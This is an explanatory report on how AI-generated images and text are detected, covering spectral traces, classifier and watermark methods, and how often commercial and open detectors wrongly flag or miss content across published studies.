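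A generated image never passed through a camera's sensor, so it should lack the pattern a sensor leaves in a photograph. A missing pattern is hard to use as evidence that an unknown picture was generated, because an examiner without the camera doesn't know which pattern to expect, and heavy editing can remove the pattern from a real photograph.

Generators also differ in how strong a fingerprint they leave. In the 2022 study, Stable Diffusion and GLIDE, an early text-to-image model, showed clear peaks, but DALL-E 2 and ADM showed much weaker ones. Developers can suppress the peaks. *A Closer Look at Fourier Spectrum Discrepancies for CNN-generated Images Detection* (2021) identifies the last enlarging step as the likely source of discrepancies in the finest detail. *On the Frequency Bias of Generative Models* (2021) removed the peak at the highest frequencies by adding a penalty for unnatural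 spectra to the generator's training.

A generated image without peaks in its spectrum may still have the wrong balance of coarse and fine detail. In photographs, a wave's power falls roughly with the square of its frequency. Corvi and colleagues found in 2023 that the spectra of generated images differ from those of photographs at middle and high frequencies. Generators rendered diagonal detail especially poorly. Some also reproduced flaws in their training data. Two diffusion models trained on JPEG-compressed bedroom photos produced images that contained the compression's grid.

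### Networks trained on real and generated images

A detector can use the spectrum directly. *Image Generation Models* (2026), a history of the field, describes a method by Durall and colleagues that reduces the spectrum to a single curve and passes it to a classifier. Zhang and colleagues gave a neural network the full spectrum of each colour channel. They also built a simulator that passes real photographs through a GAN-like network. This adds the pattern left by enlarging to the photographs, so the detector can train without images from the GAN it is meant to detect.

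The detector that much later research builds on works from the pixels. In *CNN-generated images are surprisingly easy to spot... for now*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2019) tested whether a network trained on images from one generator could recognise images from others. They trained ResNet-50, a standard image network, on 720,000 images. Half were real, and half came from 20 versions of a generator called ProGAN, each specialised in one type of object or scene. The network takes a square of 224 × 224 pixels cut from the picture, applies layers of learned filters to it, and outputs a score for how likely the picture is to be generated. Training works as it does for text classifiers.

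Wang and colleagues blurred about half of the training images and saved about half as JPEGs of varying quality, so the network had to rely on cues that survive blurring and compression. Detection improved for most of the other generators, even on unaltered test images. It got much worse for a model that sharpens low-resolution photos, probably because its output differs from real photos only in the finest detail, which blurring removes.

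It is unclear what the network learned. Wang and colleagues sorted generated images by score and found little connection with how realistic the images looked, except for two generators, so the network probably relies on low-level traces. Some of these may be peaks in the spectrum, but the network must also use patterns that don't show up as peaks or fine detail, because ProGAN, the only generator in the training data, has relatively few peaks, and the network still recognised ProGAN images perfectly after blurring.

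### Why a detector can miss the next generator

The network from 2019 transferred well between GANs but failed on diffusion models. *Towards Universal Fake Image Detectors that Generalize Across Generative Models* (Ojha, Li and Lee, 2023) reports that a detector of this kind recognised 99.6% of real photos but only 3% of images from a latent diffusion model. Its overall accuracy was 51%, close to chance, because it labelled almost every image real.

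Ojha and colleagues attribute this to how the network is trained. It can separate ProGAN images from photographs by learning only ProGAN's pattern and calling everything else real, without learning what photographs have in common. "Real" then becomes what they call a "sink" class for any image without the pattern. When they plotted the network's internal features, ProGAN images formed a tight, separate cluster, and diffusion images were mixed in with the photographs.

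Their remedy was to use features that nobody had trained for this task. CLIP, a general vision model, learned to match 400 million images with their captions, and it turns any picture into a list of 768 numbers, φ(x). Ojha and colleagues left CLIP unchanged and tried two simple classifiers on top of it. One stores the lists for all the training images, finds the stored list closest to that of the new picture, and copies its label. The other gives each of the 768 numbers a weight and converts the weighted sum into a score between 0 and 1:

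score = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·φ(x) + b))

Training adjusts only the weights w and the constant b, so the classifier has little capacity to memorise one generator's pattern. Although all the generated training images came from ProGAN, both versions classified images from diffusion models and other new generators far more accurately than the older network did. The result depended on CLIP's huge training set, since features from a network trained on ImageNet, a smaller collection, did not work.

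A fixed threshold can also fail on images from a new generator. Corvi and colleagues combined two networks, one trained on ProGAN and one on latent diffusion. Over 12 generators the average AUROC was 0.94, so generated images usually scored higher than real ones, but accuracy at a threshold of 0.5 was only 64.5%. Rescaling the scores with two real and two generated images per generator raised it to 87.8%. The networks had detected the traces of most generators, but their scores were in the wrong range for the threshold. For DALL-E 2, whose traces are weak, rescaling brought accuracy only to 67%. Rescaling also requires knowing which generator to calibrate for, and someone checking a picture from the internet doesn't know that.

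### Passing the image through a generator's own encoder

A latent diffusion model includes an autoencoder, which has two parts. The encoder shrinks a picture to the small internal grid and the decoder turns the grid back into a picture. Ricker, Lukovnikov and Fischer (2024), in *AEROBLADE*, pass the suspect image through both and measure how much it has changed:

error = d(x, D(E(x)))

Here x is the image, E the encoder, D the decoder, and d a measure of visual difference. The method computes d by comparing how an image-recognition network responds to the original image and to its reconstruction. A low error indicates a generated image, because the decoder can produce only a limited range of pictures. A generated image came from such a decoder and is already within that range, whereas a photograph is reconstructed as the nearest picture the decoder can make and loses some fine detail.

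The method needs no training, but it does need the image generator's own autoencoder or a similar one. With only the autoencoder of another model, Kandinsky, it was barely better than guessing on images from early versions of Stable Diffusion. Ricker and colleagues therefore try several autoencoders and keep the smallest error. This worked even for Midjourney, whose autoencoder is secret. Stable Diffusion 2's autoencoder gave the smallest error for at least 99.5% of Midjourney's images, which suggests that the two models' autoencoders are similar. The method also maps the error across the picture, which can reveal a generated patch in a real photo. Real photos lose the most in complex areas, so a photo of a plain wall might come back nearly intact and be mistaken for a generated one.

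DIRE, an earlier and much slower method, uses a whole diffusion model instead. It turns the picture into noise step by step and then back into a picture, and gives the difference between the original and the result to a trained network.

### A compressor as a model of real photographs

Methods of this kind need a generator's parts, and trained classifiers need its images. The detector in *Zero-Shot Detection of AI-Generated Images* (Cozzolino, Poggi and colleagues, 2024) needs neither, because it models photographs instead. It uses a lossless compressor, a program that shrinks an image file without changing any pixel. The compressor predicts each pixel from its surroundings and a smaller version of the picture, and uses few bits to store the pixels it predicted well.

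A pixel value with probability p costs −log₂ p bits. Suppose the compressor gives the value 100 a probability of 1/2, and 99 and 101 a probability of 1/4 each. The value 100 then costs 1 bit and the others 2, so the expected cost is 1.5 bits. The detector's basic score is the average over all pixels of

gap = actual cost − expected cost

In a photograph that fits the model, about half of such pixels are 100 and the gap is close to zero. If a generated picture has 99 or 101 there three quarters of the time, each of these pixels takes 1.75 bits on average and the gap is 0.25 bits. A crowd scene takes more bits than a blue sky whether it is a photograph or a generated picture. Subtracting the expected number of bits corrects for this difference, as the division does in Binoculars.

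Perplexity detectors flag text that a language model predicts easily. Here the detector uses a model of photographs, so an image is suspicious when it is hard to predict. But images from GLIDE were mostly easier to predict than expected, so Cozzolino and colleagues had to treat a large deviation from the expected value in either direction as a warning.

The detector needs no generated examples, so a new generator doesn't make its training data out of date. But its performance depends on which photographs the compressor was trained on. A version trained on one large photo collection did well when the real test images came from a second collection and badly when they came from a third. A genuine picture could be flagged only because it differs from the training photos. The method also relies on full-resolution detail, and Cozzolino and colleagues warn that it may be unreliable on heavily compressed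 or resized images, which are common on the web.

### Designs of 2025 and 2026

Many recent detectors adapt a large vision model, as Ojha and colleagues did, but also retrain part of it. It is hard to teach the model to recognize the traces that image generators leave without losing its general knowledge. *How Noise Benefits AI-generated Image Detection* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes several approaches. One detector, called Effort, mathematically splits the model's knowledge into two independent parts, leaves one unchanged, and uses the other to learn about fakes.

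Other designs change the training images. B-Free and DRCT pass real photographs through a generator to reconstruct the same scene, so the network can't tell the photo from the reconstruction by what they depict. Pangram's "synthetic mirrors" serve the same purpose for text. A reconstruction can still differ from the photo in ways that have little to do with how generators work, so DDA matches each pair in its frequencies as well as its pixels.

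Li and colleagues add noise to a vision model's internal features while training it to detect generated images. When they retrained the model without noise, its training error fell sharply within about 100 steps, which they interpret as a sign that it had found an easy shortcut. The speed alone doesn't prove this, since genuine traces of image generation might also be easy to learn. But adding small random noise slowed the fall and improved detection of images from unfamiliar generators. Their full method, PiND, trains a second network to produce noise that helps more than random noise does.

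*When Detectors Forget Forensics* (2026) presents another method for keeping the network from relying on a picture's subject. Its detector, trained only on ProGAN images, averaged 97.3% accuracy on Ojha and colleagues' 2023 benchmark, 2.7 points above the best earlier method. Transfer from one old GAN to diffusion models has therefore improved a great deal, but the benchmark contains no images from the generators people use in 2026.

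### What resizing, compression and cropping do to the traces

By the time someone checks a picture, it has usually been through a phone, a messaging app or a social network, any of which may alter the pixels.

Resizing computes new pixels as weighted averages of old ones. If the striped row from earlier (6, 5.7, 6, 5.7) shrinks to half its length, each pair becomes 5.85 and the stripes disappear. A smaller reduction may keep a pattern but change its frequency. At 80% of the original size, a pattern that repeated every 4 pixels repeats every 3.2, and its peak shifts from 0.25 to about 0.31 cycles per pixel, so a detector that checks for a peak at 0.25 may miss it. Some detectors cause this damage by shrinking every picture to a standard size before analysing it. Corvi and colleagues recommend cutting out squares at the original resolution instead.

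JPEG compression divides a picture into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels, represents each block as a sum of waves, and rounds the strengths of the waves, most coarsely for those that carry the finest detail. The rounding erases faint detail, including many of the traces that generators leave. It also adds a grid that repeats every 8 pixels, the same spacing as the pattern left by a generator that enlarges by a factor of 8. In the 2023 study, strong compression completely hid Stable Diffusion's pattern. A crude search for regular peaks might therefore miss a compressed fake or flag a compressed photo.

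A screenshot copies only what is on the screen, so it loses any label stored in the original file. If the phone shows the picture at a different size from the original, the screenshot also contains resized pixels.

Cropping does the least harm because it doesn't change the remaining pixels. But it leaves fewer repetitions of the pattern to measure, so keeping only a quarter of the pixels roughly doubles the random noise in the measurement.

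Altering images affects some detectors more than others. When Corvi and colleagues cropped, resized and compressed their test images, a detector based on spectral peaks did no better than guessing. A network trained on heavily altered images still ranked most pictures correctly, but its accuracy at the fixed threshold fell to 62%.

### Reading a watermark

Generator traces are accidents, and nobody designed them to survive a messaging app. A watermark is deliberate. Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025), in *SynthID-Image*, describe the system that Google uses for all its AI-generated pictures, which had marked over ten billion images and video frames by October 2025. It consists of two neural networks. The encoder makes tiny changes to the finished picture, and the decoder, which is the watermark reader, looks for them. In simplified form, the two train together as follows:

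1. The encoder marks a picture, within a limit on how much the picture may visibly change.
2. The training program applies random alterations, such as cropping or compression, to the marked picture and to an unmarked one.
3. The decoder scores both, and the program adjusts the two networks so that marked pictures score higher and unmarked ones lower.

The mark can also carry a message. A version for Google's partners holds 136 bits in a 512 × 512 pixel image, which is enough to record which model or customer produced the image.

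To choose a threshold, Gowal and colleagues compare a picture's score with the scores of n pictures known to be unmarked:

p = (1 + number of unmarked pictures that score at least as high) / (n + 1)

Suppose 4 of 9,999 unmarked pictures score as high as the one in question. Then p is 5/10,000, or 0.0005. If the reader reports a mark only when p is at most 0.001, it will falsely report one in no more than about 1 in 1,000 unmarked pictures, as long as they resemble the ones used for comparison. A similar comparison with marked pictures allows the reader to return no answer in unclear cases.

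This makes a positive result different from a high classifier score, which means that the picture resembles generated images in the training data. A photograph with unusual noise or heavy editing may resemble them too, but ordinary photography doesn't add SynthID's mark. Still, the mark shows only that a picture went through the encoder, which works on any image, including a photograph. Concluding that AI made the picture assumes that Google uses the encoder only on AI output and that nobody forged the mark to discredit a real photo. Gowal and colleagues treat forgery as a serious threat and suggest, as one defence, checking that the picture also matches a stored record of something Google's models generated.

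As with Anthropic's text marks, a negative result is much weaker evidence. The picture may come from a generator that leaves no mark, or someone may have heavily altered a marked picture or rebuilt it with another generator. At the picture desk in the first section, 2% of photos were fake, and a pass from the classifier lowered the chance that a photo was fake to about 0.2%. If 30% of the fakes carry a mark that the reader can find, a negative result lowers that chance only to 1.4%. If all the fakes come from generators that leave no mark, the chance stays at 2%.

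## How often text detectors are wrong

Text detectors got their bad reputation in 2023, mostly with good reason. *Testing of Detection Tools for AI-Generated Text* (Weber-Wulff et al., 2023) found that none of the 14 tools it tested reached 80% accuracy. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, could not offer a dependable detector either, and withdrew its own classifier that July.

By 2024 the better tools made far fewer mistakes, but still enough to hurt people. For the Businessweek investigation *AI Detectors Falsely Accuse Students of Cheating*, Davalos and Yin (2024) ran GPTZero and Copyleaks on 500 application essays submitted to Texas A&M University in the summer of 2022, a few months before ChatGPT appeared. The essays came from a public records request, so the detectors had almost certainly not trained on them. The tools wrongly flagged 1% to 2% of the essays, some with nearly 100% certainty.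 They flagged about 9% of 305 essays from the following summer. If the error rate had stayed the same, at least three quarters of those flags were right, but about three to six applicants were wrongly flagged.

Moira Olmsted, who was training to be a teacher, got a zero in 2023 after a detector flagged one of her reading summaries. She has autism and told her university that she writes in a formulaic way. She got the grade changed but was warned that her teacher would treat another flag like plagiarism. Olmsted said the detector was Turnitin's. Turnitin declined to let Businessweek test it.

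### Commercial detectors in 2025

Jabarian and Imas found lower error rates a year later. They tested detectors on 1,992 human texts from before 2020, of which 1,000 were excerpts from novels and the rest were news articles, blog posts, résumés and reviews. For every human text, four language models each wrote a counterpart of similar length and content. With the threshold at 0.5, Pangram flagged none of the human texts, OriginalityAI about 0.1% and GPTZero 0.7%. Pangram missed between 1.3% and 2.7% of the AI texts, depending on which model had written them, and GPTZero missed between 0.3% and 2.9%. OriginalityAI's miss rate ranged from 2.7% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 37% for Claude Opus 4.

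Jabarian and Imas also gave each detector its best threshold for each kind of text. Choosing thresholds after seeing the answers makes every detector look more accurate than it is, but the results still show how errors vary with genre and length. Each cell below gives the false positive rate, followed by the share of AI texts missed from whichever language model was hardest to detect.

| Genre | Average length of human texts | Pangram | GPTZero | OriginalityAI |
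|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novels | 967 words | 0% / 0% | 0.5% / 3.2% | 0.3% / 0.6% |
| Résumés | 790 words | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0.1% / 0% |
| News | 460 words | 0.1% / 0.3% | 1.0% / 1.7% | 0.3% / 1.0% |
| Blogs | 199 words | 0% / 1.0% | 0.5% / 4.5% | 0% / 2.1% |
| Restaurant reviews | 133 words | 0.8% / 2.0% | 1.0% / 7.0% | 2.2% / 4.5% |
| Product reviews | 80 words | 0.5% / 0.5% | 2.4% / 5.0% | 1.7% / 1.6% |

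Reviews were the hardest genre overall, probably because they are short. GPTZero missed 12% of the product reviews under 50 words written by Claude Opus 4. Pangram missed only 1.5% of these but wrongly flagged 1.9% of human-written reviews of that length. OriginalityAI returned an error for some passages this short. A website that screens product reviews therefore can't rely on error rates measured on novels.

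### Setting the tolerable error rate first

Detection companies don't disclose the thresholds behind their verdicts, so comparing them fairly requires a fixed limit on false positives, called a policy cap. When Jabarian and Imas set the cap at 0.5%, only Pangram met it without losing much of its ability to catch AI text. GPTZero and OriginalityAI did much better with a 1% cap.

GPTZero is hard to adjust to a cap on false positives because so few of its scores lie between the extremes. Its false positive rate was 0.71% at every threshold from 0.1 to 0.9, so an institution that wants at most 0.5% would have to look for a threshold above 0.9.

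At the strictest cap, 1 false flag in 10,000 human texts, Pangram still missed only about 1% of most models' texts. But the sample had only 1,992 human texts, so a single false flag would be a rate of 0.05%, which exceeds the cap. Pangram therefore met the cap by flagging none of these texts, which is weak evidence that its false-flag rate would be that low on other texts.

A cap on false flags also holds only for the kind of text used to set the detector's threshold. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) set the threshold of an open version of Pangram so that it would flag 1% of human texts from a benchmark. On webpages from before 2022, it flagged 4.5% of English-only pages and 28.5% of pages that mixed English with another language. The false flags clustered on particular websites, which suggests that page templates triggered them. A university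 would do better to set the threshold using essays that its own students wrote before ChatGPT was released.

### Tests from 2026

Epoch AI tested the same three commercial products in June 2026. It used 495 human-written passages of about 500 words each, all from before 2022, by 99 established authors. The passages were split evenly between blogs, fiction and scientific writing. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of them as AI-written. OriginalityAI flagged 19, of which 16 were fiction. The test also included 297 passages that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote from short, plain prompts. Pangram missed none of these, OriginalityAI missed one and GPTZero missed two.

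The detectors did worse when the models imitated a particular author. Pangram missed 10% of these passages, GPTZero 11% and OriginalityAI 18%. In scientific writing, all three missed about a quarter or more. Pangram missed 16 of the 33 scientific passages by Gemini, though with so few passages the true rate could be anywhere from a third to two thirds. Rewriting AI text to disguise its origin also lowers detection rates, by amounts that vary widely between detectors.

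OriginalityAI seems to miss less AI text than it did in 2025 but wrongly flag more human text. In 2025 it flagged almost no human text and missed up to 37% of a model's output. In Epoch AI's test, it caught nearly all plainly prompted AI text but flagged 4% of the human passages. The two tests used different texts, which may explain part of the change. But *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026), which compared seven detectors, also found that OriginalityAI had higher rates of both detection and false flags.

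Pangram's false positive rate has stayed low on many kinds of writing. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (Nakajima and Mizuno, 2026) tested it on 5,000 abstracts from a scientific journal, and *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026) used 306 abstracts from four fields. For the blog post *Pangram Seems to Work and Students Don’t Like It*, a university teacher checked 278 old reading responses. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* has the largest set of texts from standard benchmarks and covers Pangram 4.1, a version from late 2026.

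| Test | Human texts | Flagged by Pangram | Flagged by GPTZero | Flagged by OriginalityAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jabarian and Imas | 1,992 | 0 | about 14 | about 2 |
| Epoch AI | 495 | 0 | 0 | 19 |
| Karr and colleagues | 306 | 0 | 0 | – |
| *Pangram Seems to Work and Students Don’t Like It* | 278 | 0 | – | – |
| Nakajima and Mizuno | 5,000 | 1 | – | – |
| Visokay and colleagues | 20,100 | 2 | – | – |
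| *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* | 9,687 | 0 | – | – |

Together, the tests produced 3 false flags in about 38,000 texts, which fits the company's own estimate of 1 in 10,000. The tests used several versions of Pangram. Some samples were small, and finding no false flags in a small sample does not prove that the rate is zero. Most of the texts had been public for years, so Pangram may have been trained on some of them.

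Private texts avoid that last problem. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, studied applications to a US master's programme from 2020 to 2025, each with five essays. Pangram labelled at least one essay "AI" for an average of 0.3% of applicants from before ChatGPT, or roughly 0.06% of essays. This is still very low, but several times the rate on public texts. The difference could come from Pangram's training data, the older version that Isley and colleagues used, or the nature of admissions essays.

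Pangram 4.1 also caught about 97% of the fully AI-written texts in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*. One of the paper's authors works at Pangram Labs, but the results don't favor the company's detector. Gemini 4 Carbon, a general-purpose model with a simple prompt, did equally well, catching 97% of the AI texts and flagging 1 of the 9,687 human ones. GPT-6.1 Sol, also prompted, was about as accurate and cost $27 per 1,000 documents, compared with $376 for Pangram.

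Accuracy depends heavily on which chatbot is used. In a smaller sample, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash misclassified about 14% of fully human documents as AI prose. GPT-4o, from 2024, classified the prose correctly 55% of the time, barely better than chance. To check that newer models had not memorised the benchmarks, the researchers collected 1,000 news articles published after all the models were released. The leading models agreed with Pangram on 93% to 98% of them. This check can't measure accuracy, because nobody knows for certain who wrote the articles.

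### Why critics and defenders quote such different figures

Critics of text detectors can cite error rates of 30% or 80%, defenders can cite 0.01%, and all of these figures may come from careful studies. Some of the high error rates are old, and others come from free detectors. The open classifier in Jabarian and Imas's test, which was trained on GPT-2 text, flagged 95% of human texts as AI-generated at a threshold of 0.5. Nakajima and Mizuno set four open detectors, including Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT, to a false positive rate of 1%, and each missed more than two thirds of the abstracts that language models had rewritten. By contrast, Pangram and GPTZero made no mistakes on 200 human and 200 AI texts in *Synthetic Sources* (2026), a study of the pages that AI search engines cite.

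Even two products from the same company can differ widely. Visokay and colleagues ran the open and commercial versions of Pangram on 20,100 webpages from before 2022. The open version flagged 1,593 pages, and the commercial version flagged 2 others.

Users sometimes run several detectors to compensate for a weak one. Ken Sahib, a multilingual student in Davalos and Yin's article, got a zero from a teacher who told him, "Every tool I tried produced the same result". Such agreement is weaker evidence if the tools tend to make the same mistakes. Visokay and colleagues ran the open Pangram model and Binoculars on 1.77 million English pages from before 2022. The two detectors flagged 5,278 of the same pages, close to the 5,422 expected if their errors were unrelated. Acting only when both agreed would have kept false flags to 0.3% of pages, but it would also let more AI text through. Each detector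 caught about 72% of the AI texts in the RAID benchmark, and the measured overlap between their misses implies that both would flag only about 58%.

Flagging a text as soon as any one detector objects has the opposite effect. Nakajima and Mizuno trained 23 detectors, one for each of 23 language models, and set each to a false positive rate of 1%. At least one of them flagged 11.9% of human abstracts. (Had their errors been independent, it would have been 1 − 0.99²³, or 21%.)

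Miss rates also depend on which language model wrote the text, and they can change suddenly when a company releases a new one. Nakajima and Mizuno had each of the 23 models condense abstracts from before ChatGPT into key points and write new abstracts from them. A detector trained on a company's earlier models usually caught over 85% of the next model's abstracts, but only 27% of GPT-5's and 4% of those from Meta's Muse-Glimmer. These two models also differed most from their predecessors in vocabulary. Across all pairs of models, the more their word frequencies differed, the worse a detector trained on one did on the other (a rank correlation of −0.85).

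Retraining on the new model mostly solved this, since a detector trained on a model's abstracts typically caught 99.9% of that model's output. A single detector trained on examples from all 23 models, which is closer to what companies sell, still missed a third of Muse-Glimmer's abstracts. Training only on recent models doesn't work either, because detectors trained on the latest OpenAI models caught almost none of GPT-4's abstracts.

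Pangram's results were also uneven. Version 3.3.2 wrongly flagged only 1 of the 5,000 human abstracts, but it labelled 6.5% of GPT-5's abstracts and 80% of Muse-Glimmer's "fully human-written". It also missed more AI-written abstracts in the health sciences (45%) than in the social sciences (27%). Quoting only the false positive rate or only the Muse-Glimmer result would therefore misrepresent Pangram's accuracy. Pangram retired this version on 30 September 2026, and its successors may do better.

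### Text that AI has edited

The widest disagreements are over text that a person wrote and a language model then edited. Davalos and Yin found that Grammarly's spelling and grammar suggestions barely changed a detector's verdict, but asking Grammarly to "improve" an essay or make it sound academic could change the verdict from 100% human to 100% AI.

Some scientific conferences let reviewers polish their reviews with AI but not generate them. Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026), in *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, tested whether detectors could enforce such a rule. They took reviews from 2017 or earlier and had language models improve the grammar, flow and clarity while preserving the content. Pangram labelled 3.1% of the polished reviews and none of the untouched ones "AI", while GPTZero labelled 3.4% of the polished reviews and 1% of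 the untouched ones "AI". Both caught over 95% of fully AI-written reviews.

A 3% rate of false flags is low for a rough survey but high when a flag is used to accuse someone. NeurIPS, a large AI conference, received over 75,000 reviews in 2025. If reviewers had polished all of them in the permitted way, a 3% rate would have led to over 2,250 wrongful accusations. This rate does not apply to longer documents. In 2026 NeurIPS rejected 178 papers from one of its tracks because Pangram had flagged a large share of their passages. Saha and colleagues point out that if each passage of a polished paper had an independent 3% chance of a false flag, Pangram would almost never flag more than half of the passages. An author's style might make the errors cluster, but this cannot be tested on reviews of about 350 words.

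Karr and colleagues report much higher figures for what they call light edits. They asked Gemini 3 Flash to rewrite published abstracts and make them sound more human, and did not limit it to grammar. Pangram flagged 64% of the rewritten abstracts from 2013 to 2015 and 80% of those from 2023 to 2025, while GPTZero flagged 38% and 49%. Karr and colleagues conclude that detectors penalize honest writers who only wanted help with their prose, but their prompt allowed broader changes than that. Saha and colleagues told their models to preserve the content and discarded any review that grew by more than a quarter, which probably explains much of the gap between 3% and 64%. They also found that a review is more likely to be labelled "AI" if the reviewer doesn't ask the model to keep the content the same, because the model then tends to add new points.

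Pangram flagged 64% of the AI-refined abstracts from 2013 to 2015. Whether those flags are mistakes depends on the journal's rules. They are false positives if the journal allows such rewriting, but if it forbids it, they are correct and Pangram missed the other 36% of violations.

Karr and colleagues also ran the detectors on unrefined abstracts from 2023 to 2025. Pangram flagged 15% of them, ranging from 2% in chemistry to 27% in theology, and GPTZero flagged 9%. These are not reliable false positive rates, because the abstracts' authors may have used AI. Many probably did, since neither detector flagged any abstracts from 2013 to 2015 in the same four fields.

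Benchmarks also differ in how they label edited text. Some of those used in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* label any text that has passed through a language model as AI prose, including a set in which the model typically changed 2% of the words. Pangram reports AI assistance only above a certain amount of editing. The paper excludes Pangram from the comparison on edited texts because it would have lost points for using a different definition.

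### "Mixed" verdicts

Both Pangram and GPTZero can label a document "mixed". Epoch AI counted that label as a miss when AI had written the whole passage. If "mixed" had counted as a detection, Pangram would have missed 6.1% of the passages that imitated an author instead of 10.1%, and GPTZero 8.8% instead of 10.8%.

The choice matters more for human texts. Isley and colleagues, who received free access from GPTZero, calculated false positive rates on the essays from 2020 to 2022 for several definitions of a flag. The ranges below run from the lowest to the highest yearly rate.

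| What counts as a flag | Essays wrongly flagged | Applicants with at least one wrong flag |
|---|---|---|
| GPTZero: "AI" with high confidence | 0.1–0.3% | 0.5–1.4% |
| GPTZero: "AI" or "mixed", any confidence | 1.0–1.6% | 4.7–6.8% |
| Pangram: "AI" | 0–0.1% | 0.2–0.5% |
| Pangram: "AI" or "mixed" | 1.4–2.8% | 6.3–11.9% |

Under the broadest definition of an error, GPTZero's error rate on these essays is about the same as the 1% to 2% that Businessweek reported in 2024, but under the narrowest it is up to ten times lower. A school comparing two published error rates therefore needs to know which verdicts each study counted as errors.

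The applicants' rates are higher because each submitted five essays. The 2022 deadline was the day after ChatGPT's release, so hardly any of that year's applicants could have used it. An admissions office that treated Pangram's "mixed" verdicts as evidence of AI use would still have suspected almost one in eight of them.

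## How often image detectors are wrong

Image detectors make far more mistakes than the best text detectors, and most of their mistakes are missed fakes. No image detector in a public test comes close to Pangram's accuracy on human texts. Results also vary more between tests, since a picture may come from any of hundreds of generators and usually loses detail as it passes through apps and websites.

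### Free detectors, as released

Most people who download a free detector use it without retraining it or adjusting its threshold. In *How well are open sourced AI-generated image detection models out-of-the-box*, Ren, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested 16 published methods this way, running 23 trained versions of them on 12 datasets with the threshold at 0.5. The best, Community-Forensics, averaged 75% accuracy by one of the paper's figures and 78% by another. The worst, a version of the network that Wang and colleagues introduced in 2019, averaged 37.5%.

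Guessing would give 50% on a test with equal numbers of real and generated images. Ren and colleagues describe their test sets as balanced, but one detector scored 0.2% on one of them. That score is hard to explain unless almost all the images in the set were generated and the detector labeled nearly all of them real. The averages therefore probably mix overall accuracy with the share of generated images detected.

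They also hide large differences between datasets. A detector called SAFE classified 99.8% of one dataset correctly and 3.2% of another. The rank correlation of detectors between pairs of datasets ranged from 0.01 to 0.87, with a median of 0.52, so the detector that does best in one published comparison may do badly in the next.

The age of the generator explains much of this. Averaged over all the detectors, accuracy was about 79% on images from 2020 and 2021 generators but 38% on images from 2024 generators. Accuracy was 87% on images from ProGAN, which many detectors were trained on, but 24% for Midjourney v7, 21% for Flux Dev and 18% for Firefly v4.

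Ren and colleagues conclude that training images matter more than a detector's design. Their best evidence is AIDE, which they tested in three versions that differ only in training data. On a collection of images from 46 generators, the version trained on a broad dataset scored 54% and the one trained on ProGAN scored 5%. But the results for DRCT, another detector family in the study, suggest the opposite. Two DRCT networks of different design, trained on the same Stable Diffusion 1.4 images, averaged 72% and 51%. Training the better one on images from Stable Diffusion 2.0 instead changed its average by only 0.3 points. This is a weak test of training data because the two generators are closely related, but the gap between the two networks shows that design can make a difference of 20 points.

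Community-Forensics was trained on varied data and combines five models, and either could explain its lead. It still scored only 35% to 42% on the newest commercial generators. Ren and three co-authors work for ScamAI, which sells a detector and benefits when free ones look weak.

### What sharing a picture does to the error rates

Li, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Artificial Intelligence Generated Image Detection a Solved Problem?*, retrained 11 detectors on the same images from ProGAN and Stable Diffusion 1.4 to remove differences in training data. They then tested the detectors on the 25 sets of images in their AIGIBench benchmark. SAFE was the most accurate, at 79.9%. It correctly identified 96.8% of the real photos and 63.0% of the fakes.

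Few users would see a catch rate near 63%, though, because SAFE's rate varied widely with the source of the images. It caught 99.8% of the images from Flux but only 1.8% of those from DALL-E 3, 16% of the generated pictures the researchers collected from social networks, and 9% of those from AI art sites. The CLIP-based detector by Ojha and colleagues caught more fakes on average (71.5%) but flagged over a quarter of the real photos.

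AIGIBench then retested the detectors on the same images saved as JPEGs at quality 50, which is fairly strong compression. SAFE's catch rate fell to zero, and nine of the 11 detectors caught less than 8% of the fakes. The same nine now passed at least 96% of the real photos, so they would seem to have improved if judged only by false positives. This fits Ojha and colleagues' account of "real" as a sink class, meaning that detectors label an image real when they don't find the traces of a fake, because compression erases those traces. The network by Wang and colleagues caught slightly more fakes after compression than before (17% against 12%), perhaps because its training includes compressed images.

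Li, Wang and colleagues, in *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation*, sent 10,000 real and 10,000 generated images through services such as WhatsApp, Telegram and X, two to six times each, instead of simulating the compression. They also printed, displayed or projected the images and then scanned or photographed the result. Their dataset, RRDataset, covers everyday life as well as subjects such as war, disasters and politics. They tested 17 detectors after fine-tuning nearly all of them on part of the dataset, an advantage that a downloaded detector lacks. They also tested 10 general-purpose models that accept images, and 192 people.

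The table shows the share of generated images that each detector recognised. The first row gives the average calculated from all 17 detectors' results.

| | Original file | After sending | After scanning or re-photographing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 17 detectors | 73% | 48% | 34% |
| DRCT (best overall) | 94% | 93% | 64% |
| AIDE | 79% | 75% | 76% |
| DIRE | 90% | 90% | 1% |
| SAFE | 98% | 1% | 2% |
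| GPT-4o | 96% | 79% | 69% |
| People, everyday scenes | 65% | 47% | 42% |
| People, war, disasters, politics and similar | 46% | 23% | 29% |

The detectors' accuracy on real photos hardly changed. On average, they recognized 85% of the originals as real, 89% after sending and 85% after scanning or re-photographing. These changes therefore mostly made the detectors miss fakes rather than flag real photos as fake. GPT-4o was an exception, as its accuracy on real photos fell from 93% to 77% after re-photographing.

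DIRE, which compares a picture with a diffusion model's reconstruction of it, still worked on images sent through the apps but caught almost none of the fakes that had been photographed or scanned. A photo of a screen contains a camera's noise and lens effects, like any other photograph. RRDataset labels it "AI" if the screen showed an AI-generated image, which is what a fact-checker wants to know, but a detector that relies on pixel traces may find the camera's traces on top of the generator's.

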